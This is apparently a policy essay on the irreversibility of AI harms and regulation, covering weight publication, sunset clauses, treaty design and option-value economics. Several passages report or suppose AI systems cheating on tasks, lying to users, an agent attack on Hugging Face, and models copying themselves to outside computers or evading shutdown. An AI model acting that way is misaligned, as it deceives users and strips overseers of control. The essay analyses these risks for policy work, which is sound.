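Most AI harms leave people able to correct mistakes. A company that runs a faulty model on its own servers can usually repair or withdraw it. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. Faults like this are common enough to provide plenty of evidence that companies can fix them. Some effects are harder to fix. If a model invents a criminal accusation against somebody, the story may stay in search results and people's memories long after the company has corrected the model.

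Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is irreversible because undoing it would require finding and deleting every copy, including those on private computers in other countries. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Even MIRI's treaty contains no measures to stop people from using these models. The harm from publication is much less certain, because it depends on what the model can do. Scher said in August 2025 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. But developers can't always tell in advance what a model will be able to do, so they may discover that it is dangerous only after publishing it.

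A society that came to depend on AI for most of its office work could in principle go back, but employers would have to hire and train people for jobs that software had taken over, and some of the people who knew how to do those jobs would have retired. Research on earlier economic shocks suggests that places that suddenly lose their main industry often decline for a long time. This is decent evidence that sudden job losses are hard to reverse, but only indirect evidence about AI, which might replace workers more gradually or create other work for them.

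A seizure of power using AI would be harder to reverse than past coups. Dictators have needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and have often fallen when enough of these refused. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted mainly of AI systems would not have that weakness, so opponents would need to take control of the systems or defeat them. Scher and colleagues estimate, based on how AI companies work today, that between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the case rests on reasoning about how rulers would act if they no longer needed human soldiers and officials.

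To recover from a loss of control, people would have to find and shut down every copy of a system that was trying to stop them, perhaps without being able to trust their own computers. NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a proposal by Jon Truby for a UN-backed emergency plan. The plan would include agreed warning signs, triggers for declaring a crisis, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. Such a plan might well help against a system that was dangerous but still limited, though Truby warns that a superintelligence would probably have anticipated what people would do.

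Developers don't fully control what their AI systems do. By 2025 researchers had documented models that cheated on tasks and lied to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because it did real damage outside a test. But people could still stop the system in every case, so the claim that they couldn't stop a more capable one is an extrapolation.

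Extinction is irreversible and nobody can observe it in advance, so estimates of the risk have to rest on argument and expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They think even a 10% risk of extinction is intolerable, since governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the nuclear estimates draw on decades of experience with reactors, while the AI figures are based on researchers' beliefs, and the survey question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

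The harder a harm is to undo, the weaker the evidence about it tends to be. This would be true whether or not the danger was real, because a society can observe many faulty products but at most one extinction. Weak evidence therefore doesn't prove safety, but it isn't a reason to assume the worst either.

### A proposed threshold

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, tries to turn distinctions like these into a rule for regulators, called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses the Baseline if it meets three conditions: nobody can repair what it damaged within a period that matters for policy; it changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, in many settings at once; and it spreads faster than any central authority can correct it.

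Regulators would then match the response to the harm. They would deal with repairable faults in the ordinary way. For permanent harms that affect only a few people, they would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless. Harms that cross the Baseline would call for precautions in the product's design, such as human oversight that leaves a record, a level of uncertainty at which the system must hand a decision to a person, deliberate delays in the interface, and labels that show where content came from. When AI destroys jobs by working as intended, Duseja would leave the response to economic policy.

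A rule that treats irreversibility separately from severity is useful, since a terrible accident may be repairable when a modest one is not. But the rule is hard to apply, because whether a harm counts as irreversible depends largely on how long regulators are prepared to wait for recovery. Clerical workers who lose their jobs may not recover within five years, while their region may have recovered within thirty. Regulators would also have to judge how far a harm will spread before it has spread, which brings back Collingridge's dilemma.

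Duseja's main examples are misinformation, defamation and job losses, and the rule fits them better than it fits the harms that Miotti and MIRI fear. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed millions of people, the deaths would be irreversible, but it isn't obvious that they would meet the condition about trust, and content labels would do nothing to prevent them. Even for misinformation, the evidence is incomplete. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false claim after reading a correction, but that doesn't show that AI has permanently changed what a population believes. The Baseline also counts only the irreversibility of AI's harms, so a regulator could follow it without ever asking whether the precaution would be hard to remove.

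### How having no rules locks things in

While a government postpones regulation, the AI industry's vested interests keep growing. Scher illustrates their size by comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. These figures overstate the gap, because the first measures a year's sales and the second a company's stock-market value. Scher puts the real gap at about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would still make the AI industry a far more formidable opponent of regulation than the chemical industry was.

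Some of that money pays for political influence. Browne believes that the heads of AI companies, who used to warn openly of extinction, now blur the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation. Miotti complains that most policymakers have heard only the executives' account of the profits to come. Both are campaigning for a ban, and neither offers much evidence about the executives' motives. Whatever those motives are, a safeguard that depends on a company's goodwill can disappear when the company changes its mind. According to Bilge, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute can evaluate a company's models only if the company agrees.

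Governments may become harder to restrain as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that any state had a large secret AI facility in 2025, but they expect that to change as governments recognize the strategic value of superintelligence. Once several governments have secret facilities, they will find it hard to believe each other's promises to stop.

A race can also continue because each side expects the other to race. Carlsmith gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a government thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the government does better to race too, since this lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it more say over the world that follows. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the government will probably prefer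 to hold back as well. Either pattern can last once it has begun, so two governments may keep racing even though both would rather stop, just as companies can get stuck with the worse of two testing standards.

In this example, neither government needs to be forced to stop as long as it trusts the other to stop too, and people who insist that the other side will always race make a race more likely. Carlsmith says real governments may not fit the model. For example, a government that doesn't believe the risk of extinction is real will race whatever its rival does.

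The absence of rules is not yet locked in. Interest groups make a law harder to pass, but they haven't made it impossible. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada calling for binding limits on superintelligence. In 2026 the Trump administration, which tends to oppose regulation, used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both. A government that can do this to a leading company still has the power to act, but it might lose that power if hospitals, banks and its own armed forces came to depend on the models.

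### Could people adapt instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be important but will change society at a speed people can follow. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people adopt new technology especially slowly, partly because existing rules require them to. If AI spreads like this, people will see many of its harms while they are still small.

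Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, not just on how intelligent it is. Engineers already know how to limit a machine's permissions, monitor its behaviour and cut it off if it goes wrong, and they can use these methods on AI without having solved alignment. To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as the filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Their general aim is resilience, which means having enough separate defences that no single failure is fatal, and being able to recover from the failures that do occur. Restricting AI to a few organisations could undermine resilience by creating single points of failure and leaving defenders with weaker tools. If AI is a normal technology, a drastic ban would make the world less safe.

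This argument is persuasive for harms that people can repair, and it explains why so many past alarms about technology came to little. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may act first. For example, AI that can break into power grids and hospital networks may arrive before engineers have finished securing them.

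Both sides can cite Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 the company held it back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti writes that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that dangerous abilities arrive slowly. Yet the delay gave defenders time to prepare, as a resilient society would want, without a ban. It did depend on one company's voluntary decision, which a competitor might not have made.

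Slow adoption may also protect us less than it seems to. AI companies can use a new model themselves on the day they finish training it, without waiting for hospitals or other customers to buy it. If AI does more and more of the work of building AI, the most important adoption will happen inside a few firms that are eager for it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents did very little damage and that people contained the problem by ordinary means.

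To make their case against early restrictions, defenders of resilience would have to show three things. The first is that security improves fast enough when attackers suddenly become more capable. The second is that AI research meets real bottlenecks even when AI does most of it, which may be true because experiments still take time and computing power. The third is that people will still be able to switch systems off after coming to rely on them. A long record of incidents that people caught and repaired would support their case, but mainly for harms that resemble the earlier ones.

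Those who want to act first need a convincing account of how a model inside a company could lead to harm that nobody can stop. Researchers can test parts of that account without waiting for a disaster, for example by measuring whether agents can copy themselves to outside computers, pay for their own computing power or evade shutdown. Advocates of acting first would also have to show that their proposed institution would reduce the danger and not merely drive the work into secret laboratories. A worldwide ban needs much more of this evidence than a law requiring safety cases, because society would lose far more from a ban if the danger turned out to be manageable.

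## The case for building capacity first and making rules that expire

Some people fear both that institutions are hard to undo and that governments need years to build good ones. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, conclude that governments should prepare to regulate AI now but hold back from binding limits until they know more. Preparing means collecting information from AI companies, hiring people who can understand it, and designing powers that officials could use quickly. A related idea, which also has supporters outside this camp, is to write any binding rules so that they expire or adjust as the technology changes.

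### Prepare now, restrict later

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to govern them. Third, governments will inevitably oversee a technology that matters so much to national security. Fourth, governments need years to build institutions that can do this well, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

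Opponents of new institutions usually stress uncertainty, while people who want to act early stress how many years preparation takes. If both are right, a detailed rulebook written today would probably be wrong, and a government that did nothing now would have nobody competent to write a better one later.

The strategy is radical because it calls for governments to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. Its proponents argue that so much is at stake that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile. Their only worry is damage to innovation. This is reasonable for money, but political capital is scarcer. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so legislators who use their one opportunity to pass a reporting law may not get another to pass a stronger one.

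Winter and Bullock agree with much of the libertarian complaint about regulators. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because dirtier power stations kept polluting the air. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might be just as important militarily. If some regulation is coming anyway, companies are better off with a regulator who understands them. An unprepared government that panics may act harshly or incompetently. The export controls that the Trump administration used against Anthropic look like an example, since they are a tool meant for foreign trade.

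Winter and Bullock think strict precaution, which would forbid companies to build anything they can't prove safe, is just as mistaken. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so this rule would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, however much harm the prohibition did. Some scholars answer that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a small chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. The point about authoritarian states has much less force against a treaty that China has signed than against a ban that only democracies adopt, though Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future.

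Where evidence is lacking, the case for building capacity first relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. But that record can only include technologies humanity has survived, so it is poor evidence about one that might kill everyone.

Other advocates of early regulation want governments to predict where AI is going and legislate ahead of it, but Winter and Bullock think governments are terrible at this. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. A government that guesses wrong may also struggle to change course, because regulation tends to be "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect".

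Most of their own measures would give governments information. Companies would publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send more sensitive details, such as safety test results, to a government office in confidence. Auditors would check whether the plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The burden could be tiny. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so a measure this light can be easy to undo even when there is good reason to keep it.

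Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report serious dangers to a designated agency, even if their company has broken no law. When they were writing, it was probably legal for a company to release a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone.

Governments would need experts to make sense of all this, and AI companies can pay them many times what a ministry can. Winter and Bullock suggest higher salaries, faster hiring and a reserve corps of people from industry to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

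Two of their proposals would protect a government's later choices more directly. One is better security at AI companies, because a government cannot control how a model is used once a foreign state has stolen its weights. The other is that Congress should not override state AI laws until it has federal rules to replace them. In 2025, a budget bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock think Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban once it had passed, so a law against regulating AI can also lock in a mistake.

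### Rules that change or end

An if-then rule imposes no duty until a stated trigger occurs. A law might require a developer to tighten security and delay release if tests show that its model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Companies whose models never reach that point would pay for little more than testing, and legislators could decide on the response before anyone was frightened. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that works partly like this. Developers training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to accept audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks proved unacceptable.

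A rule like this works well only if its trigger is reliable. Small changes in how testers word their questions can alter the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests can't yet certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would like to see tests that nobody could dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a weapon. Such a trial would be more convincing but would take longer.

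When AI is improving quickly, a limit has to be triggered well before an ability becomes dangerous, because testing and enforcement take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability becomes catastrophic at 100 points on some scale and is rising by 5 points a month. Companies test every three months, assessors need a month to interpret the results, and officials need two months to enforce a limit. The limit could then take effect up to six months after a model reached the trigger. The ability would rise by 30 points in that time, so legislators would have to set the trigger at 70 or below. If progress were twice as fast, they would have to set it at 40 or below, and many harmless models would set it off.

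Legislators can leave a definition to an agency instead of fixing it in law. Many AI rules apply only to models that take more than a certain amount of computation or money to train, and any fixed figure soon goes out of date. The $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047 would have gone out of date within months. Proposals for AI treaties set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers think regulators should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. No legislature can work that fast, but an agency might come closer.

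Letting an agency set the threshold weakens democratic control. It may also lead to the growth in scope that Hanson predicts, because the agency can keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Winter and Bullock would limit what legislators delegate and have elected politicians supervise the agency. Legislators could, for instance, let it change the threshold but not the kind of harm the agency was created to prevent.

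A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to find a majority to renew it, whereas normally its opponents have to find a majority to repeal it. A law that few people still want therefore lapses. But legislators can renew laws out of habit or fear. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Useful laws can also lapse when a divided legislature can't agree to renew them.

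A sunset clause on a pause in AI development would protect people from a permanent ban, but it would also encourage an overhang. Everyone would know when the race might restart, and companies could stockpile chips and ideas until then.

Scheduled review is a weaker tool, because the rule continues if the reviewers do nothing. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, provides for meetings every three years. Critics could present new evidence there, but the treaty would stay in force whether or not anyone found the evidence convincing.

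Treaties can also include a withdrawal clause, which lets a country leave after giving notice, or an escape clause, which lets it set aside an obligation in difficult circumstances and remain a member. Koremenos notes in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the law of treaties presumes a country can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention ending or leaving it, so negotiators who want to allow withdrawal should include a clause that permits it.

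### How common expiry and exit are

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos randomly sampled 234 international agreements from the UN's treaty collection. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that most have a fixed term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80% of the economic ones. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she finds that 70% of the agreements have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no fixed term, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

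Treaties are therefore not inherently permanent, and an AI treaty without an end date or an exit clause would be unusual. But the figures only show what treaties allow, and countries may seldom use their exit clauses. The sample also includes many modest agreements, such as those to sell surplus crops, which have little in common with a treaty to contain a dangerous technology.

Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a commitment stronger. In 1962 the main coffee-exporting countries wanted export quotas to keep the price up. Brazil and Colombia hoped to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to export more. A permanent agreement would probably have been impossible, but a temporary one gave each country a reason to keep its promise for a few years and then bargain again. Between the agreements of 1962 and 1983, Brazil's quota fell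 from 39.2% of the total to 30.8%. The countries cooperated through successive temporary agreements for about twenty-five years.

Fixed terms may also shorten negotiations. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). Part of that difference may arise because negotiators choose fixed terms for easier subjects. Still, if AI changes substantially every few months, a five-year treaty that governments can sign next year may be worth more than a permanent one that takes twice as long to negotiate.

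Governments have also used a fixed term to agree on a very dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed a fixed term for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but eventually gave way to countries without nuclear weapons, as Koremenos describes in *(Re)discovering the continent*. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Supporters of expiring rules can argue that countries signed because they weren't committing themselves forever and renewed because the treaty had proved useful, while sceptics can argue that the expiry date still led to a permanent treaty.

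A fixed term helps most when people learn something before it ends. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos models countries that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them and find out through experience. The greater their uncertainty, the more they want a short agreement that they can renegotiate. Random variation in the results makes a short agreement less attractive, because it makes the agreement's own effects harder to identify. This could be a serious problem for AI. If a treaty runs for five years without a catastrophe, the treaty may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or everyone may have been lucky.

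### Two treaties built to change

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that adjusts quickly. As signed in 1987, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required members to cut their consumption of CFCs to half of the 1986 level. The cut would apply by default unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise. Members soon decided that half was not enough. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* sets a limit of a quarter of the 1986 level from 1994 and zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and extra time for developing countries.

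Members can tighten these limits without ratifying a new treaty. They base each change on a scientific and technical assessment, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. Members then try to reach consensus. If they fail, the change can pass with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of those cast by developing countries and a majority of those cast by other members. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

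Members adopted one set of changes in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of it came into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). A change can be as small as one figure. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, which manufacturers were using as substitutes for CFCs. Members used the procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

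But members can adjust limits only on chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and governments must then ratify the amendment. An AI treaty could similarly let members change a computing threshold by vote, but require fresh consent from each country to cover a new activity, such as running models rather than training them. That would allow quick corrections and still put some limit on the growth in scope that worries Hanson.

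The comparison with AI is less encouraging in other respects. Members used the procedure mostly to tighten limits, so it is better evidence that governments can update a treaty as science advances than that they can reverse a mistake. Scientists could also track the ozone layer and governments could count tonnes of CFCs, whereas no instrument measures how dangerous AI has become. Better tests might partly solve this problem, which is a good reason to fund them early.

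Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, began in 1964 with deliberately temporary agreements. The United States was then far ahead in satellites, and its chosen company, Comsat, managed the new system and held about 61% of the investment and votes. European governments wanted to take part without making American control permanent while the technology was so young. The members therefore signed interim agreements and aimed to have permanent ones in force by the start of 1970.

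They missed that date by three years. Negotiations on the permanent agreements began in 1969, but the agreements took effect only in February 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the United States, which benefited from them, could wait. But the members did eventually replace those terms. The permanent agreements capped any one member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40%, and Comsat later gave up managing the system.

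Intelsat's members agreed to start before they agreed on how to share power, and a provisional AI body might start the same way. But if its founders want the provisional terms to end on time, they should make sure any country that benefits from those terms loses something by delaying, for example by having its extra votes lapse on the deadline. The United States might then refuse to join. Intelsat also offered its members a share in a working satellite system, whereas a body that only restrained AI would have much less to offer.

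### Will governments build anything in advance?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a modern Intelsat is possible. In the 1960s the United States wanted to lead an alliance and was willing to make concessions to hold it together. He argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that this has changed, and that international bodies designed before powerful AI arrives have almost no chance. The United States already has most of the leading companies and needs little from other countries to regulate them. Inspections would expose secrets that the United States and China both guard closely. Other governments have little leverage and often little understanding of AI.

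This problem is worse because negotiations take years, and a government's priorities change every time it discovers that AI matters more than it thought. Officials who begin by discussing deepfakes may find halfway through that their leaders now care about weapons or jobs. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, heads of government reopened earlier compromises and the law nearly failed.

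Leicht therefore expects agreements to follow events. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and America had little need of more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which did not last, was narrow and dealt with a danger that everyone already understood. He thinks AI agreements will come the same way, perhaps after a cyberattack, with tired leaders making decisions at two in the morning, and he wants experts to have short, separate proposals ready for that moment. He admits that treaties written in a crisis can be very bad, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

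Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. The call at the UN for mandatory testing came after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that an incident can create demand for rules. But the attack did not persuade the United States, the government that mattered most.

The ozone treaties are a partial counterexample. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention contained no limits on CFCs, but it committed members to research and gave them a place to negotiate. After the discovery, they needed only two and a half years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. Lawyers call a broad treaty like this, to which governments add specific obligations later, a framework convention. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think it may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI. They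 also warn that many framework conventions have achieved little, and they would include firm duties from the start wherever governments already agree.

Leicht's advice is sensible for dangers that give a survivable warning. But a proposal held in reserve will be useless if the first unmistakable sign of trouble is a system that nobody can stop. His objection applies less to national capacity, because a country can hire testers and require reports without anyone else's consent. That capacity would also mean that someone involved in emergency decisions understood the proposal.

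### Too weak, or too lasting?

Many people who want to act now would say that this approach is too weak. An easy exit makes a treaty worth less to everyone who stays. If the United States thinks China may leave an AI agreement in two years, it has a reason to keep a secret programme ready, and China can reason the same way. The coffee exporters could accept this risk because the worst result of a breakdown was a lower price. If an AI treaty broke down, the race might resume with better chips on both sides. A short term therefore suits duties that can lapse without much harm, such as sharing test results, much better than it suits a halt.

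A government can also know about a danger without being able to stop it. Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against an American company over a contract. That is a good reason for caution. But a well-staffed testing office might discover that a company's model is copying itself to outside computers, and the company might refuse to shut it down. If nobody has the legal power to force a shutdown, legislators will have to pass a law in the middle of the crisis, and Winter and Bullock themselves stress how rarely Congress passes laws.

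Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that correcting a decision depends on whether the evidence can reach a body with the authority to act on it. A regulator with strong powers but too few qualified staff can fail this test, as would an office of experts with no powers. Governments could close much of the gap between evidence and authority with a narrow if-then law passed in advance. It might let an official order a company to stop for thirty days when specified evidence appeared, and require a court or legislature to approve anything longer. This would still carry some risk of abuse, but less than a general emergency power.

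Winter and Bullock also don't name the evidence that should end the preparation phase. In April 2026 they wrote that some regulation might become necessary once transformative systems with military uses were "imminent or underway". By September, Amodei was saying that AI had begun to help build its successors. Some readers would take that as proof that the time had come, but others will always be able to say that it hasn't. Like a pause, preparation for regulation can continue indefinitely if nobody has agreed on what would end it.

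People who fear new institutions have the opposite complaint. A testing office may outlive its purpose as easily as any other agency. Officials whose job is to look for dangers will tend to find them, and once they have powers they will be tempted to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agency, and that the powers to collect reports and test models are hard to abuse. This is a fair but partial answer, and they concede that reporting duties could grow until they hurt innovation. Reporting that took an occasional email under the Biden administration could come to require a compliance department.

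Even so, it is hard to design a policy that doesn't need such an office. Ball worries a great deal about path dependency, but his proposal to let private organisations regulate AI companies still relies on a competent government body to oversee them. If AI progress stalls, a country that built a testing office will have wasted some money and may have trouble closing the office. That is a much smaller mistake than an unnecessary worldwide ban. Legislators can make it smaller still by giving the office a permanent right to collect information but attaching a sunset clause to any power to stop companies from training or releasing a model.

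## How to weigh one irreversible mistake against another

A government deciding whether to create an AI institution has to consider how likely it is that the institution will prove unnecessary, how likely it is that going without one will prove a mistake, how much harm each error would do, and what it could learn by delaying the decision. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution.

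### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve wild land or develop it, when development would destroy it for good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logging a forest now is worth 100. Keeping it is worth 160 if its plants turn out to yield medicines and 20 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, keeping it is worth 90 on average, so a planner who compares 100 with 90 will log.

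Now suppose biologists will know about the plants in five years, and by then the timber will be worth only 90. If the news about the plants is good, the planner keeps the forest and gets 160. If it is bad, the planner logs and gets 90. Waiting is worth 125 on average, 25 more than logging at once. Option value comes entirely from being able to act on the news, and a planner who logs today loses it. Arrow and Fisher argued that planners should count this loss against any irreversible project.

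Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later found that this result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

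Economists measure option value in two ways. One is the gain from waiting instead of acting at once, which is 25 in the forest example. The other is the gain from new information for a planner who has already decided to wait. In the example this is 35, because the forest would be worth only 90 without the biologists' news. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two measures are equivalent. Traeger (2014) shows in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that they are related but distinct. A government deciding whether to act now needs the first measure, because the second leaves out the value lost by delaying.

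Waiting has no option value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* says of ignorance that time can't resolve. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, notes from earlier research that whoever waits must also have a credible right to act later, and that the possible loss must be limited. Both conditions are in doubt for advanced AI, because a government may find that it can no longer restrain an industry it has come to depend on, and the possible losses include extinction.

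The forest planner can wait by leaving the trees alone, but with AI, both supporters and opponents of new rules can claim to be keeping options open. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies option theory to AI bills and treats passing a law as the step to delay. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI lawless, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it. Rinehart's only comment on existential risk is that detecting it matters more than preventing it, but detection doesn't help unless someone can still act on the warning.

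In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the technology instead. In their model, society learns about the risks over time and does best to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

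In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1998) put both kinds of irreversibility into one calculation. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the government later drops the rule that required it. This sunk cost is a reason to wait. But acting early can also prevent permanent damage, such as the loss of an ecosystem, and this "sunk benefit" is a reason to act. Pindyck points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

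He also reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad. If a pollutant never clears and the policy against it has no sunk costs, then the faster people are learning about the damage, the less they should pollute in the meantime. If some of the policy's costs are sunk, uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either more or less. So besides showing that a mistake would be irreversible, one has to estimate how large each loss would be.

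*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) does this for an imaginary pollutant. Factories emit 300,000 tons of it a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant clears naturally each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. A government could permanently end the emissions at a cost of $2 billion. Discounted at 4% a year, the damage prevented would be worth $2.5 billion, so by an ordinary analysis the government should adopt the policy now, for a net gain of $0.5 billion.

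But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage from then on is $10 or $30 per ton, which are equally likely. The policy would be well worth its cost at $30, but at $10 it would prevent only $1.25 billion of damage and the government would be better off without it. The government can act now, or wait ten years and act only if the damage proves high.

By acting now, the government gives up $1.330 billion of savings, because it must pay the $2 billion immediately instead of waiting ten years with an even chance of never paying at all. It gains $1.243 billion, of which $0.824 billion comes from preventing ten years of emissions and $0.419 billion from preventing later emissions in the case where the government would have let them continue if it had waited. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, even though the policy easily passes the ordinary test.

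If the pollution clears half as fast, at 1% a year, the gain from acting now rises to $1.492 billion while the savings from delay stay the same, so acting now is the better choice. Pindyck correctly presents this as the effect of greater irreversibility, but pollution that lasts longer also does more damage in total, and the policy's ordinary net benefit doubles to $1 billion, so the example doesn't separate how lasting the harm is from how serious it is.

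Next, Pindyck returns the clearing rate to 2% and lets the government drop the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost. If the policy costs money every year, the government can recover the cost by ending that spending, without needing a refund. Acting now then gives up $0.726 billion and gains $0.824 billion, so it is again the better choice. The gain is smaller than before because the government would let emissions resume if the damage proved low, but the cost falls by more.

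Adopting the policy early breaks even if the government can later recover about 75% of its cost. Below 62.5%, the right to reverse the policy is worth nothing, because the government would recover less than the $1.25 billion in damage from renewed pollution. So making a policy slightly easier to reverse may not strengthen the case for adopting it early. For example, if nearly all of an AI law's costs fall in its first year, a clause that ends the law after ten years recovers very little.

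Pindyck doubts that environmental policies are usually so easy to reverse. He cites the US Clean Air Act as one that is not, and writes that adopting or changing a policy involves "large sunk costs of a political nature". How far this applies to treaties and agencies depends on their history.

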